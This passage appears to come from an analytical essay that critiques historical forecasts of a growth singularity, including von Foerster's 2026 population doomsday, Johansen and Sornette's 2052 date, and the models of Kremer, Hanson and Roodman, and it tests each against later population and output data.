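*Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) took up the argument in the letters pages of *Science* the following March. According to the historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the replies defended both the mathematics and the conclusions. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern reports finding in the archives that von Foerster wrote the replies alone. Von Foerster mistook one of the letters for an attack and submitted a withering rebuttal, then had to rewrite it at the last moment when he learned the letter was a joke.

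Critics also argued that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply, as IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports. The objection was sound, and Ediev still makes it. Women can have only so many children, and births seldom exceed 50 a year per thousand people in any large population. Even if nobody died, that would cap growth at 5 per cent a year, but the equation requires more than 5 per cent from 2007 onwards. This calculation, already possible in 1960, shows that the law had to break down at least about twenty years before its singularity time.

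The article also answered a different objection, that food would run out. For over a hundred generations, people had always developed enough technology to feed themselves, and the authors were confident that they would do so for at least three more. Our great-great-grandchildren would therefore "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. Under the equation, population density reaches one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before the singularity. The argument about food may well be right, but it has no bearing on how many children people can have or want.

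### Levels and growth rates

Judged by the number of people, the usual standard, the forecast did well for thirty years. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) reports that the equation was on track through 1973, which is probably Serrin's finding. By today's estimates, the population in 1973 was about 12 per cent above the curve, so the equation's figure was too low. Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus, writes that hyperbolic growth consistently outperformed demographers' conventional projections, which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s.

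The next table compares the equation with United Nations estimates. The populations are for 1 January, except in the last row. All figures are rounded.

| Date | Population, equation | Population, actual | Growth rate, equation | Growth rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
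| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 0.9% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 billion | infinite | 0.8% |

MacEachern says in SciTechDaily that the population began to fall behind the forecast around 1993, and the equation crosses the UN estimates late that year. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms puts the halfway point in 1994 and says the population was still ahead of the forecast then. The difference may be due only to rounding. If the exponent is 1 instead of 0.99 and the scale stays the same, the curve is about 3 per cent lower and crosses the estimates in about 1996.

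The growth rate shows that the law had stopped working some sixteen years before the population fell below the curve. The equation requires a rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which passes 2 per cent in May 1977. The actual rate had peaked at about 2.3 per cent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK, and by 1977 it was below 1.8 per cent.

When the growth rate peaked in 1963, the equation required only about 1.6 per cent. The population was growing faster than that, so a decline in the rate could have been a return to the curve rather than a failure of the equation. The two rates crossed around 1975. From then on, the required rate rose every year while the actual rate gradually fell.

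Population lags behind changes in the growth rate because it is the result of all past growth. When the actual growth rate fell below the predicted rate, there were still about 12 per cent more people than the equation predicted. The actual rate was 0.3 percentage points below the predicted rate in 1980, 0.6 in 1985 and 1.0 in 1990. This shortfall narrowed the gap between the actual and predicted populations, so the population forecast became more accurate. The two populations matched in late 1993, when the predicted growth rate was about twice the actual rate.

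An analyst in 1977 could not have been sure, because the gap was only a quarter of a percentage point and China, with more than a fifth of the world's people, had not held a census since 1964. By 1985 there was much less doubt, although the population was still 9 per cent above the forecast.

Two other checks agree with this one. The equation implies a slope of 1.01 on a plot of the logarithm of the growth rate against the logarithm of N. But from 1963 to 1990 the population rose from 3.2 to 5.3 billion while its growth rate fell from 2.3 to 1.7 per cent, which gives a slope of −0.6, so the feedback exponent had changed sign.

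One can also keep the exponent at 0.99 and calculate the singularity time from the growth rate in a given year. The 1963 rate gives 2006, twenty years earlier than the published date. The 1975 rate gives 2030, the 1990 rate gives 2048 and the 2020 rate gives 2130. After 1975, the estimated date moved later by more than one year per calendar year.

The forecast's stated error of 5.5 years extends to the middle of 2032, so strictly the forecast is still open. But a singularity in 2032 would require the population to be growing by 18 per cent a year now.

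### How the growth ended

Ediev attributes the rapid population growth of recent centuries mainly to falling mortality, above all among children. He thinks the hyperbola may reflect a real feedback between population and knowledge, in which knowledge keeps more people alive. If so, the coalition argument of 1960 was broadly right about the past.

Falling death rates can raise population growth only by a limited amount. Suppose a country has 40 births and 35 deaths a year per thousand people, and so grows by 0.5 per cent. If deaths fall to 10 per thousand, growth rises sixfold to 3 per cent. After that, even eliminating death would add only one more percentage point. Each improvement in survival raises the growth rate once, but extrapolating a law fitted while survival was improving implies that these increases will continue indefinitely.

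Then births fell as well. IBTimes UK lists the usual causes: easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, city life and changing ideas about family size. Ediev cites surveys in which people almost everywhere want about two children. Knowledge and wealth, which had once sped up population growth, were now slowing it, so the feedback exponent turned negative instead of just shrinking to zero.

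World totals gave hardly any sign of this in advance. Birth rates had been falling in France since about 1800, and later in other European countries, so the evidence existed in 1960. But von Foerster and colleagues used figures for the whole world to smooth out migration and local fluctuations, and this also hid the slowdown already under way in some countries.

Their article does propose lower fertility as a remedy. A control mechanism called a "peoplo-stat" would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little more than two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Ediev remarks that people had evidently already built in the mechanism. MacEachern suggests that von Foerster may have been betting on women's freedom to decide for themselves, and thinks he won.

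Perhaps he did, if the article was meant as a warning. Its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and that condition had failed by the late 1970s. The condition excuses the authors, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use such a curve to date an event. A singularity time is useful only if the law continues to hold, and the 1960 fit, however close, contained no information about whether it would.

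Those who looked back in 2026 mostly reached the same view. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told DeGeurin that the growth rate had peaked in the early 1960s, and, as UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* summarises his verdict, the model matched reality only until the demographic picture changed. Birchenall finds no fault with the mathematics either. In his view the mistake was to turn a passing demographic change into a timeless law, and he expects the same mistake from people who now extrapolate falling birth rates or progress in AI. To make the point he extends Japan's natural decrease of 0.77 per cent a year to the whole planet, and announces that the last people will be gone on 5 May 3108. (At a constant 0.77 per cent, some two million would still be alive.)

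### Whether computers took over

Another defence is that population stopped following the curve because it was the wrong quantity to track. Perhaps the total capacity for thought diverges instead. Until about 1960 people supplied practically all of that capacity, so population was a good measure of it. Since then computers have supplied a growing share, which a head count doesn't include. Valentin2026's first candidate quantity, human brains and machines combined, would fit this description.

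Alexander (2019) makes a related argument in *1960* but does not defend the predicted date. He argues that slower population growth cancelled the singularity, because technological progress no longer led to more people and hence more researchers. Machinery made up for some of the missing people in production, but not in research. AI may change that by turning money directly into researchers.

This is a reasonable idea, and the feedback equations don't require researchers to be people. However, it defends the 2026 forecast after the fact, and the concern in Valentin2026 about hand-picked measures applies to it. For the substitution to count as a success, several points would have needed a written commitment, ideally by the mid-1970s, before population fell behind the forecast.

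One choice is the exchange rate between computers and people. If the total has to follow the 1960 equation, machines must make up the difference between the equation and the actual population. That difference is 0.8 billion person-equivalents at the start of 2000, 19 billion at the start of 2020 and about 200 billion at the start of 2026. In 1975 and 1990 it is negative, so computers would have to count as a negative number of people. Raising the scale of the curve by 12 per cent removes the negative values, but this is another choice made with the answer in mind.

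The required contribution from machines also grows more slowly than computing ordinarily does. It rises about 25-fold between 2000 and 2020, while anything that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold. A fixed exchange rate could therefore match the required contribution in either year, but not in both.

The commitment would also have to cover several years. The equation requires a growth rate of 14 per cent at the start of 2020, 53 per cent at the start of 2025 and 114 per cent at the start of 2026. A quantity that grows by a steady 40 per cent a year has no singularity, yet it matches the required rate exactly in the middle of 2024. A single measurement at that time would seem to be strong evidence for the equation. It takes several measurements to test whether the growth rate itself keeps rising along the curve, as the equation predicts.

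Finally, the forecaster would have to define failure by specifying the published series, the growth rate, the deadline, and how far the data may deviate from the curve. If the new quantity is computing power without people, the 24 population estimates no longer support the date, and a new fit has to supply both the exponent and the singularity time. The same is true of Alexander's version, because a feedback loop that stopped in the 1960s and starts again with AI researchers would start from a different level and at a different speed, so there would be no reason to expect it to end in 2026.

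## World output and share prices with the singularity date fixed in advance

By 2001 world population growth had been slowing for about three decades, and the 1960 forecast of a singularity in 2026 looked doubtful. That year Johansen and Sornette moved the date to 2052, give or take ten years. They also claimed much broader support for the singularity, arguing that world output and six share indices were approaching one at the same date as population. If they are right, birth and death rates alone cannot explain the singularity.

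The population figures were United Nations estimates from the year 0 to 1998, and the output figures were estimates by the economist J. Bradford DeLong for the same period. The longest share index was the Dow Jones, which a research foundation had extended backwards from 1896 to 1790. The S&P series began in 1871. The indices for Latin America, Europe, the world, and Europe, Australia and the Far East combined began between 1920 and 1938. The logarithm of every series curves upwards when plotted against time, so no single exponential describes any of them.

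### Choosing the date first

Different pairs of singularity date and exponent can fit the data almost equally well, so Johansen and Sornette fixed the singularity time t_c in advance. They then plotted the logarithm of the data against log(t_c − t) and looked for a straight line, whose slope is the exponent z = −q. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for population, and 2040, 2050 and 2060 for output and the share indices.

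The authors wrote that this procedure gives "reliable and unique results", but the exponent q is unique only for a given date. For the S&P, q is 1.10 if the singularity comes in 2040, 1.25 for 2050 and 1.40 for 2060. For the other five indices, q also rises, by 0.09 to 0.16 for each decade the date is moved later. The authors found it remarkable that all six exponents are close to 1, but this is partly because of the dates they tried. If q kept rising at the same pace, the S&P's exponent would be about 2 for a singularity in 2100.

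A straight line doesn't show that the date is right, either. Suppose a quantity follows a perfect hyperbola that ends in 2030, and someone measures it without error every 20 years from 1800 to 2000. The points lie close to a straight line even when plotted against log(2050 − t), which puts the singularity 20 years too late. R² is 0.997, the typical misfit is under 4 per cent, and the slope gives q = 1.24 instead of 1. Estimates of population or output before 1900 are seldom accurate enough to reveal a misfit of that size. Even an exponential reaches an R² of 0.95 on the same plot, though its bend would be visible.

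For population, Johansen and Sornette found that a later singularity date fits the recent data better and the early data somewhat worse. It fits the recent data better because population growth had slowed, and a hyperbola with a later date grows more slowly over the same period. Between 1970 and 1998, a hyperbola that ends in 2030 grows by 88 per cent, as the remaining time shrinks from 60 years to 32, while one that ends in 2050 grows by only 54 per cent. Population actually grew by about 60 per cent.

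They then let the singularity date vary again, this time adding a constant A to the curve, so that x = A + B(t_c − t)^z. Most of the series had too few data points or too much noise for this fit, so they reported only three results.

| Series | t_c | z |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 2078 | −1.9 |
| Dow Jones | 2068 | −0.27 |
| S&P | 2067 | −1.3 |

The dates are fairly close together, but all three are later than the range in the paper's headline. The exponents of the two American share indices differ by a factor of almost five, although both indices follow largely the same companies. (The population coefficients seem to contain a misprint. The paper gives A as roughly zero, which would mean 11 million people in the year 0, but elsewhere it gives about 300 million.) Johansen and Sornette themselves called the date from such fits "still not very reliable".

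### The logarithm of output

For population, the test was whether the number of people follows a power law. For output and share prices, Johansen and Sornette treated the logarithm of the series as the data, then took the logarithm of that to make the plot. With z = −1, the law for population is x = C/(t_c − t), but the law for output is

x = e^(B/(t_c − t))

and its growth rate is B/(t_c − t)² instead of 1/(t_c − t). This is the growth that comes from feedback of the form x(log x)², which Ord lists among the equations with a singularity.

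The next table compares the two laws. Both series start 100 years before the same singularity time, with a value of 1 and a growth rate of 1 per cent a year.

| Years left | Hyperbola | Its growth rate | Exponential of a hyperbola | Its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 2.7 | 4% |
| 25 | 4 | 4% | 20 | 16% |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 8,100 | 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% | about 10⁴³ | 10,000% |

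The claim about share prices is far stronger than the claim about population, so "z ≈ −1" does not describe the same law for both.

The authors give two reasons for the extra logarithm: it reduces the effect of inflation, and economists care about relative changes. But an ordinary fit in log space already deals with relative changes, and steady inflation adds a straight line to the logarithm of a price, which the extra logarithm does not remove. The authors also found that removing an average inflation of 4 per cent makes no qualitative difference, which is to be expected because subtracting a straight line does not change how much a curve bends. The main concern is that American inflation varied a great deal over two centuries, and they concede that the effect of this is difficult to estimate.

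The extra logarithm also makes the result depend on the unit of measurement. Counting people in thousands instead of billions moves the population plot up without changing its slope, but with two logarithms, a change of unit also changes the slope. Multiplying the index by 100 in the authors' fitted S&P curve, as a different choice of base year might, lowers the average slope between 1871 and 2000 from 1.3 to 0.57, and the line is no longer straight. The free fits avoid this problem because the constant A absorbs the change, but the fixed-date plots have no such constant. Since the base of a share index is arbitrary, six exponents near 1 are weak evidence of a common law.

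Theory does offer a reason for several series to share one singularity time. Johansen and Sornette analyse models in which technology W and capital K feed each other, for example

dW/dt ∝ W^0.75 K^0.5 and dK/dt ∝ W^(2/3) K^(1/3)

If capital stays fixed, technology grows more slowly than an exponential, because its own power, 0.75, is below 1. Capital also grows more slowly than an exponential if technology stays fixed. When both grow, they diverge if the two powers in the first equation add up to more than 1. Here the powers add up to 1.25, so technology and capital both diverge, necessarily on the same date, with divergence exponents of 7 and 5.5 respectively.

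The algebra is the most valuable part of the paper, but it implies a different law from the one the authors tested. In the example, output follows an ordinary power law with an exponent of 6.5, with no exponential applied to it. Kremer's model, which the paper compares with its share-price exponents, also gives an ordinary power law, with z = −1 for population and output themselves.

Johansen and Sornette also report that the economist Robin Hanson had plotted the logarithm of world output, taken only once, against log(t_c − t) with t_c = 2050. He too found a reasonably straight line. The same output estimates thus appeared to fit two incompatible laws.

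### Waves on the curve

To narrow down the date, Johansen and Sornette turned to the slow swings of the data around the fitted curve. They suspected that these were part of the process and not just noise, and added a wave to the formula:

x = A + B(t_c − t)^z + C(t_c − t)^z cos(ω log(t_c − t) + φ)

Such swings are called log-periodic oscillations because they are evenly spaced in the logarithm of the remaining time, which means they get faster in calendar time. With ω = 6.3, the value for population, the remaining time shrinks by a factor of 2.7 from one peak to the next. If one peak comes 1,000 years before the singularity, the next three come about 370, 137 and 50 years before it. The spacing of the swings therefore gives a second clue to t_c, in addition to the overall steepening of the curve. The authors had already used the same formula on share prices before crashes.

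The wave adds three parameters, C, ω and φ, for a total of seven, fitted to at most 19 population estimates. The authors count only t_c, z and ω as important, since simple equations determine A, B and C once the others are known. But estimating A, B and C still uses up information in the data, however easy they are to calculate.

Adding the wave cut the typical error from 111 million people to 30 million, an improvement far larger than AIC's penalty for three parameters. But the paper notes that estimates for past centuries all come from statistical regressions, so their errors are probably autocorrelated and AIC penalizes the extra parameters too little. The record contains only about three and a half swings, and a wave with adjustable height, speed and starting point can fit that many fairly easily, whatever caused them.

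As a further check, the authors removed the trend and searched what was left for a dominant frequency. They found a peak near the expected ω. For the most complete data set, its height was 4.5. If they scaled the spectrum in the usual way, pure noise would produce a peak that high about 20 per cent of the time. For the other seven data sets, the corresponding probability ranges from 3 to 44 per cent.

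The growth rate is a simpler test, as it was for the 1960 equation. In the best fit, with t_c = 2056 and z = −1.4, the power law implies that population was growing by 2.5 per cent a year at the start of 2000. The wave could lower this by at most 0.9 percentage points, to 1.6 per cent, but the actual rate was 1.3 per cent.

### Where 2052 ± 10 comes from

The main estimate of the singularity date comes from refitting the population curve, including its wave, to eight versions of the record. Five of them start in the year 0 and end at different dates.

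| Last estimate used | t_c | Years from last estimate to t_c |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

The other three drop early estimates instead and give 2053, 2059 and 2058. Johansen and Sornette set aside the 1970 version as discrepant. The remaining seven dates run from 2043 to 2062. In the figure 2052 ± 10, 2052 is roughly the middle of that range and 10 is roughly half its width. The figure is not a confidence interval, because the seven versions share most of their data. With the 1970 version included, the range would start in 2034. The same formula had another solution, with a singularity in 2079.

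A more serious problem is that the singularity date moved 28 years later as the record grew by 30 years, and it was always about 60 years away. Repeatedly refitting a power law to exponential growth would produce much the same pattern.

Johansen and Sornette fitted a nine-parameter curve with a more elaborate wave to about 2,500 monthly values of the Dow Jones. The best solution put the singularity in 2053, which seemed to confirm the date. They had rejected most of the solutions because the parameters looked unreasonable, partly by comparison with earlier crashes. Of the five they kept, the second-best gave 2046, with an error less than 0.01 per cent larger. Even if every month counts as independent evidence, its likelihood is about 0.8 times that of the best solution. The other three gave 2067, 2009 and 2007.

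The Dow fit predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, and it is still far below 100,000. The earlier forecast was only a few years too early, which is respectable after two decades, but it required growth of only about 6.5 per cent a year from 11,000 in early 2000. The 2026 forecast required about 14 per cent a year from 2019 onwards, and growth did not accelerate to that rate.

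The authors acknowledged that population growth had slowed, but argued that real singularities are always rounded off. The growth rate had peaked in 1970, they wrote, some 80 years before the critical date, and that gap was only 4 per cent of the period studied. However, more than half of all population growth since the year 0 has come after 1970. It is also hard to say what would count as evidence against an approaching singularity if a slowdown that begins 80 years early does not.

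### Moving the end of the axis

A fixed end date can also create or hide a break in a trend. Scott Alexander's essay on the cancelled singularity graphs the doubling time of the world economy, with the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic axis. The doubling time falls along a roughly straight line for thousands of years, then stops falling around 1960. A logarithmic axis needs an end point, and Alexander picked 2020 arbitrarily.

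A commenter replotted the data with the end point at 2050 and at 2100. The last points moved closer together, and a straight line could roughly fit them. Between 1960 and 2010 the time left until 2020 shrinks sixfold, so if doubling time is proportional to the time left, it should shrink sixfold too. With an end point of 2050 it should shrink by a factor of 2.25, and with 2100 by only 1.6. An economy with a constant doubling time is therefore far off the line when the end point is 2020, but only slightly off it when the end point is 2100.

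The reply cited another graph, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that has the logarithm of output instead of time on the horizontal axis. That graph needs no end date, and it shows the same flattening. So the slowdown is probably real, although its apparent size on Alexander's graph depends on the end date. The commenter also complained that Alexander had left out several data points, including periods when the economy shrank, and changing the axis doesn't address that.

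### Later fits

Sornette kept the date in a later book on stock-market crashes. According to the Physics Today review *Why Stock Markets Crash*, he expected the world economy to shift into another regime around 2050. The reviewer called the prediction precise and bold but thought the evidence might not convince some readers.

Sornette's next analysis of population gave very different dates. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, a preprint published in a journal in 2014, fitted a power law with a constant to two separate periods. The fit to data from 1850 to 1965 put the singularity in 1988, which had already passed. The fit to data from 1970 to 2008 put it in the year 3939, but was indistinguishable from an exponential, so Hüsler and Sornette preferred the simpler exponential.

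Even that description overstated population growth. Hüsler and Sornette's exponential also includes a constant, and the part that grows increases by only 0.067 per cent a year. Over 38 years the curve is almost exactly a straight line, so the population was growing by a similar number of people each year and its growth rate was falling. They thought that the rate had recently settled at about 1.0 per cent, and noted that the population would then exceed 13 billion in 2079. The rate has since fallen to 0.8 per cent.

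In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko calls the fixed dates of 2001 arbitrary and moves the singularity back to 2030. (He quotes exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 as the 2001 results for population, but they appear to belong to the world share index.) His curve follows a hyperbola at first and then rounds off into a peak at the singularity time:

N = C / √((t_c − t)² + τ²)

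where τ sets the width of the peak. With t_c at 2040 or 2050, he can fit the data up to 2000 but not the data since, whatever the value of τ. This is evidence against those dates only if population really does follow this particular curve, which has to peak exactly when the hyperbola would have diverged.

With τ = 32 years, Yakovenko's curve has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030, but the United Nations estimate for November 2026 is already 8.3 billion. The World Bank figures he used are slightly lower, so the level alone may not refute the curve. But the curve also implies that growth should have slowed to 0.3 per cent a year by now, which is less than half the actual rate.

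## World output as a random process or a sequence of exponentials

An analyst can test for a singularity without picking its date in advance by comparing the growth rate with the size of the population or economy. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, made this comparison using a million years of population estimates. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made it using twelve thousand years of world output and allowed for random shocks. Hanson (2000) described much the same record as a few separate exponentials, which have no singularity.

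### More people, more ideas

Kremer starts from the fact that people can share an invention without using it up. Inventing the plough costs the same whether a thousand farmers use it or a billion. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. With A for the level of technology, p for population and g for research productivity per person, this gives

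(dA/dt)/A = gp

Kremer also assumes, following Malthus, that better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. Output is A p^α on a fixed amount of land, where α is below 1 because each extra farmer has less land to work. If output per person stays at a fixed level, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. With α = 2/3, for example, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people. Combining the two assumptions gives

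(dp/dt)/p = gp/(1 − α)

This is the feedback equation with δ = 1, so population growth is hyperbolic.

To test it, Kremer divided the period from 1,000,000 BCE to 1990 into 37 intervals and regressed the growth rate in each one on the population at its start. With growth in per cent a year and population in billions, the slope was 0.524, with a standard error of 0.026, and the constant was nearly zero. Plain exponential growth would give a slope of zero and a positive constant. If population followed the fitted line from its 1990 level of 5.3 billion, it would become infinite about 36 years later, close to the date that von Foerster and colleagues had named. Kremer did not expect this, because in a fuller version of his model income eventually rises so far that people have fewer children and population growth slows.

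The regression has an R² of 0.92, but 27 of the 37 intervals began with fewer than a billion people. Their points cluster in one corner of the graph, and the slope depends mostly on the ten intervals since 1850. When Kremer estimated the feedback exponent instead of assuming it was 1, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the intervals and whether he included those after 1960. He advised treating these estimates with caution.

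Kremer's other test compares separate regions rather than growth rates over time. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If people are the source of ideas, the largest regions should have advanced fastest, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. The Tasmanians lacked Australian technologies such as the boomerang and fire-making, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the chance of the five regions falling into this order by luck at 1 in 120.

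The model fits the sizes of the differences less well. Matching the Old World's density in 1500 requires a growth coefficient about six times the one in the regression. With that coefficient, the model predicts only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas and an infinite Old World population around 1573. The islands are good evidence that population contributed to technological progress, but they don't support this equation.

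### A few separate exponentials

A growth rate can rise over a million years without rising steadily. Hanson found that either a sum of four exponentials or a combination of three could describe world output over two million years. He called the three growth modes hunting, farming and industry, and their doubling times are about 224,000 years, 900 years and 6 years. World output as a whole has never kept up a six-year doubling time for long, and Roodman's figures show it doubling between 2000 and 2019. In Hanson's three-mode fit, industry complements farming instead of replacing it, so farming's slower growth still holds back total output.

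The simplest version is a plain sum of exponentials. Each mode grows at its own constant rate and dominates the total once it has outgrown the others. The total's growth rate is the average of the modes' rates, weighted by their sizes. This average can only rise, but never above the rate of the fastest mode. A plot of log x against time therefore bends upwards, as it does for a power-law divergence, but x remains finite at every date.

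A sum of four exponentials needs eight parameters, compared with three for a power law, but it can follow the bumps in the record. When Roodman plots world output on logarithmic axes against the years left until 2050, the points lie near a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as gentle waves around it. Hanson treats these waves as the main feature. His curve also allows growth to settle at a steady rate once a new mode has taken over, which fits the past sixty years better than a power law does.

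However, the curve doesn't explain why a new mode begins. In a plain sum, every mode has been growing since the start of the record. If industrial output had always doubled every 15 years, its value two million years ago would have been a fraction of a dollar with some 40,000 zeros after the decimal point. The sum is best read as a description of the totals, without a mechanism.

It is also a weak basis for forecasting the next mode. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a post to an email list, Hanson (1998) suggested that within about 50 years the economy might enter a mode with a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the 2000 paper, he expected a doubling time measured in days. Three modes give only two ratios between successive growth rates, so revising one ratio can change the forecast greatly.

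A sequence of exponentials can also reach a singularity. Suppose that industry lasts 300 years, and that every later mode is a hundred times faster than the one before and lasts for the same number of doublings. The next mode lasts three years and the one after that eleven days. All the later modes together last little more than three years, after which output is infinite. Roodman makes the same point, but Ord's objection about generation times applies here too, because real economies would have to keep reorganising ever faster, without limit.

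### Growth with random shocks

Roodman, who was then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to a single feedback law but treated history as one of many paths that it could have taken. An epidemic, for example, might have delayed the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. With δ for the feedback exponent, which he writes as B, his equation is roughly

growth rate = k x^δ − d + random shock

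The first term is the familiar feedback from the size of the economy. The constant d stands for the steady loss of productive capacity as things wear out and people forget skills. A new shock arrives at every instant and changes x, which changes all later growth.

With shocks, x^(−δ) zigzags down instead of falling to zero in a straight line. The date when it first touches zero, t_c, comes earlier after a run of good luck and later after a run of bad luck. If d is above zero, a small economy may shrink away and never reach a singularity. The model therefore gives a probability distribution for t_c that depends on where the economy starts.

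Roodman made the typical shock to the growth rate proportional to x^(δ/2). He chose this form because it gives an exact formula for the probability of every future level of output, which lets him fit the model by maximum likelihood. On simulated data, his method estimated the exponent with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for a method like Kremer's. The comparison favours his method because he generated the data with his own model.

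His preferred sample runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019, with one value per decade after 1950. It gives an exponent of 0.55, or q of about 1.8. Starting from output in 2019, the median singularity time is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. If the parameters are exactly right, the shocks alone give t_c a 90 per cent range of about 2039 to 2059. Starting from output in 10,000 BCE, the median is 1527, with a standard error of more than 3,000 years.

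The date depends on which data go into the fit.

| Data | Feedback exponent | Median t_c |
|---|---|---|
| Output from 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| Output from 1,000,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| The same, with every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
| Output from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
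| De Long's output series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |
| Population from 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 0.56 | 2175 |

The singularity date from De Long's series has already passed. Ending Roodman's series in 2000 instead of 2019 puts the singularity in 2031, so the 19 additional years of data delayed the predicted date by 16 years. Johansen and Sornette's forecast of 2052 had similarly moved later as they added data.

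In the preferred fit, the probability that output never reaches infinity is about 1 in 10^69. No historical record could justify such confidence, and the figure holds only if the equation is correct at every level of output up to infinity. Roodman's test decisively rejects exponential growth, but it doesn't rule out the other curves that bend upwards. In 1988 the economist Ronald Lee modelled the same feedback between population and technology, with growth rates that depend on the logarithms of the two quantities. His equations lead to double exponentials instead of a singularity. Kremer changed the form of the equations when he adapted them, and Roodman's model keeps that change.

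### The shortfall since 1980

For each decade, the next table compares average growth with the growth rate that Roodman's preferred equation gives for the level of output at the start of the decade. Both columns are calculated from his figures.

| Period | Growth rate, equation | Growth rate, actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
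| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

By 2019 the equation implied growth of 7 per cent a year. According to International Monetary Fund figures, world output rose by only about a fifth from 2019 to 2025, whereas the model's median path rises by about half. As with population, fast growth in the 1960s had put the level of output above the curve, which masked the later slowdown.

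Roodman found the same pattern when he fitted the model only to the data before each observation and measured how surprising that observation was. Output in the first century of the industrial revolution was higher than the model predicted, and output since 1960 was lower. Successive surprises tend to be similar, although under the model they should be independent.

Even so, the shortfall doesn't refute the model, because the model allows for a great deal of noise. At the 2019 level of output, the preferred fit implies that annual growth has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. With shocks that large, a decade that averages 3.5 per cent instead of 6 or 7 is only about one standard deviation low. Actual annual growth in Roodman's series, however, has stayed between −0.7 and 7.3 per cent since 1950. Roodman concedes that the fixed form of the shocks may give a wrong estimate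 of how random economic history is.

With an exponent of 0.55, steady growth of 3 per cent a year always puts the singularity about 60 years away, so the predicted date moves a year later with each year that passes.

Growth plausibly slowed because the feedback loop between population and technology had broken, which is also Alexander's explanation for the cancelled singularity. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory can therefore explain both the long acceleration and 150 years of steady growth in output per person in the leading economies. This is a better defence of the feedback law than bad luck. But it implies that an equation fitted to the whole record combines a period when the loop was working with one when it was not, so the resulting singularity date applies to neither period.

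Roodman replies that steady growth is the harder thing to explain. If population, capital and technology all depend on output, his more detailed growth model almost never settles at a constant positive growth rate. Economists get steady growth in standard models by assuming that at least one of the three grows at a fixed rate. He takes the singularity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the past two centuries suggest, and that it might collapse as well as accelerate. In one of his simulations, growth uses up natural resources faster than they recover, and output rises steeply before falling to zero.

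### Where the ancient figures come from

Almost every long series relies on the same few population estimates. According to Roodman, later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures, so the fact that published estimates seldom differ by more than 30 per cent is weak evidence of their accuracy. Estimates for dates after about 200 BCE draw partly on Roman and Chinese censuses, while those for earlier dates rest on archaeology and on guesses about how many people a way of life could support. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of 100 per cent for 10,000 BCE, 75 per cent for the year 1 and 25 per cent for 1700.

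The population estimates for the earliest periods may contain an arithmetic error. Hanson replaced some older figures with an estimate of half a million people for the period from one million to 500,000 years ago. Roodman noticed that multiplying the density and land area in the original source gives almost ten million. He wrote to its author, Kenneth Weiss, who was quick to assume that the paper contained an error.

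Output is even harder to estimate than population because it also requires an estimate of income per person. De Long, whose series Hanson used, found that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, income per person rose by $1,165 with each percentage-point increase in population growth. He then used this relation to estimate incomes back to one million BCE. So wherever population growth speeds up in his data, income per person also rises, and output accelerates faster than population by construction. A researcher who fits a feedback law to the early part of this series is partly measuring De Long's assumption.

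De Long also multiplied output growth between 1800 and 2000 by four to allow for better and more varied goods, but made no such adjustment for earlier centuries, so the series rises more steeply after 1800. Later estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison contradict some of the figures before 1800. Maddison estimates that income per person fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000, from $467 to $453, while De Long's method has it rising from $404 to $494.

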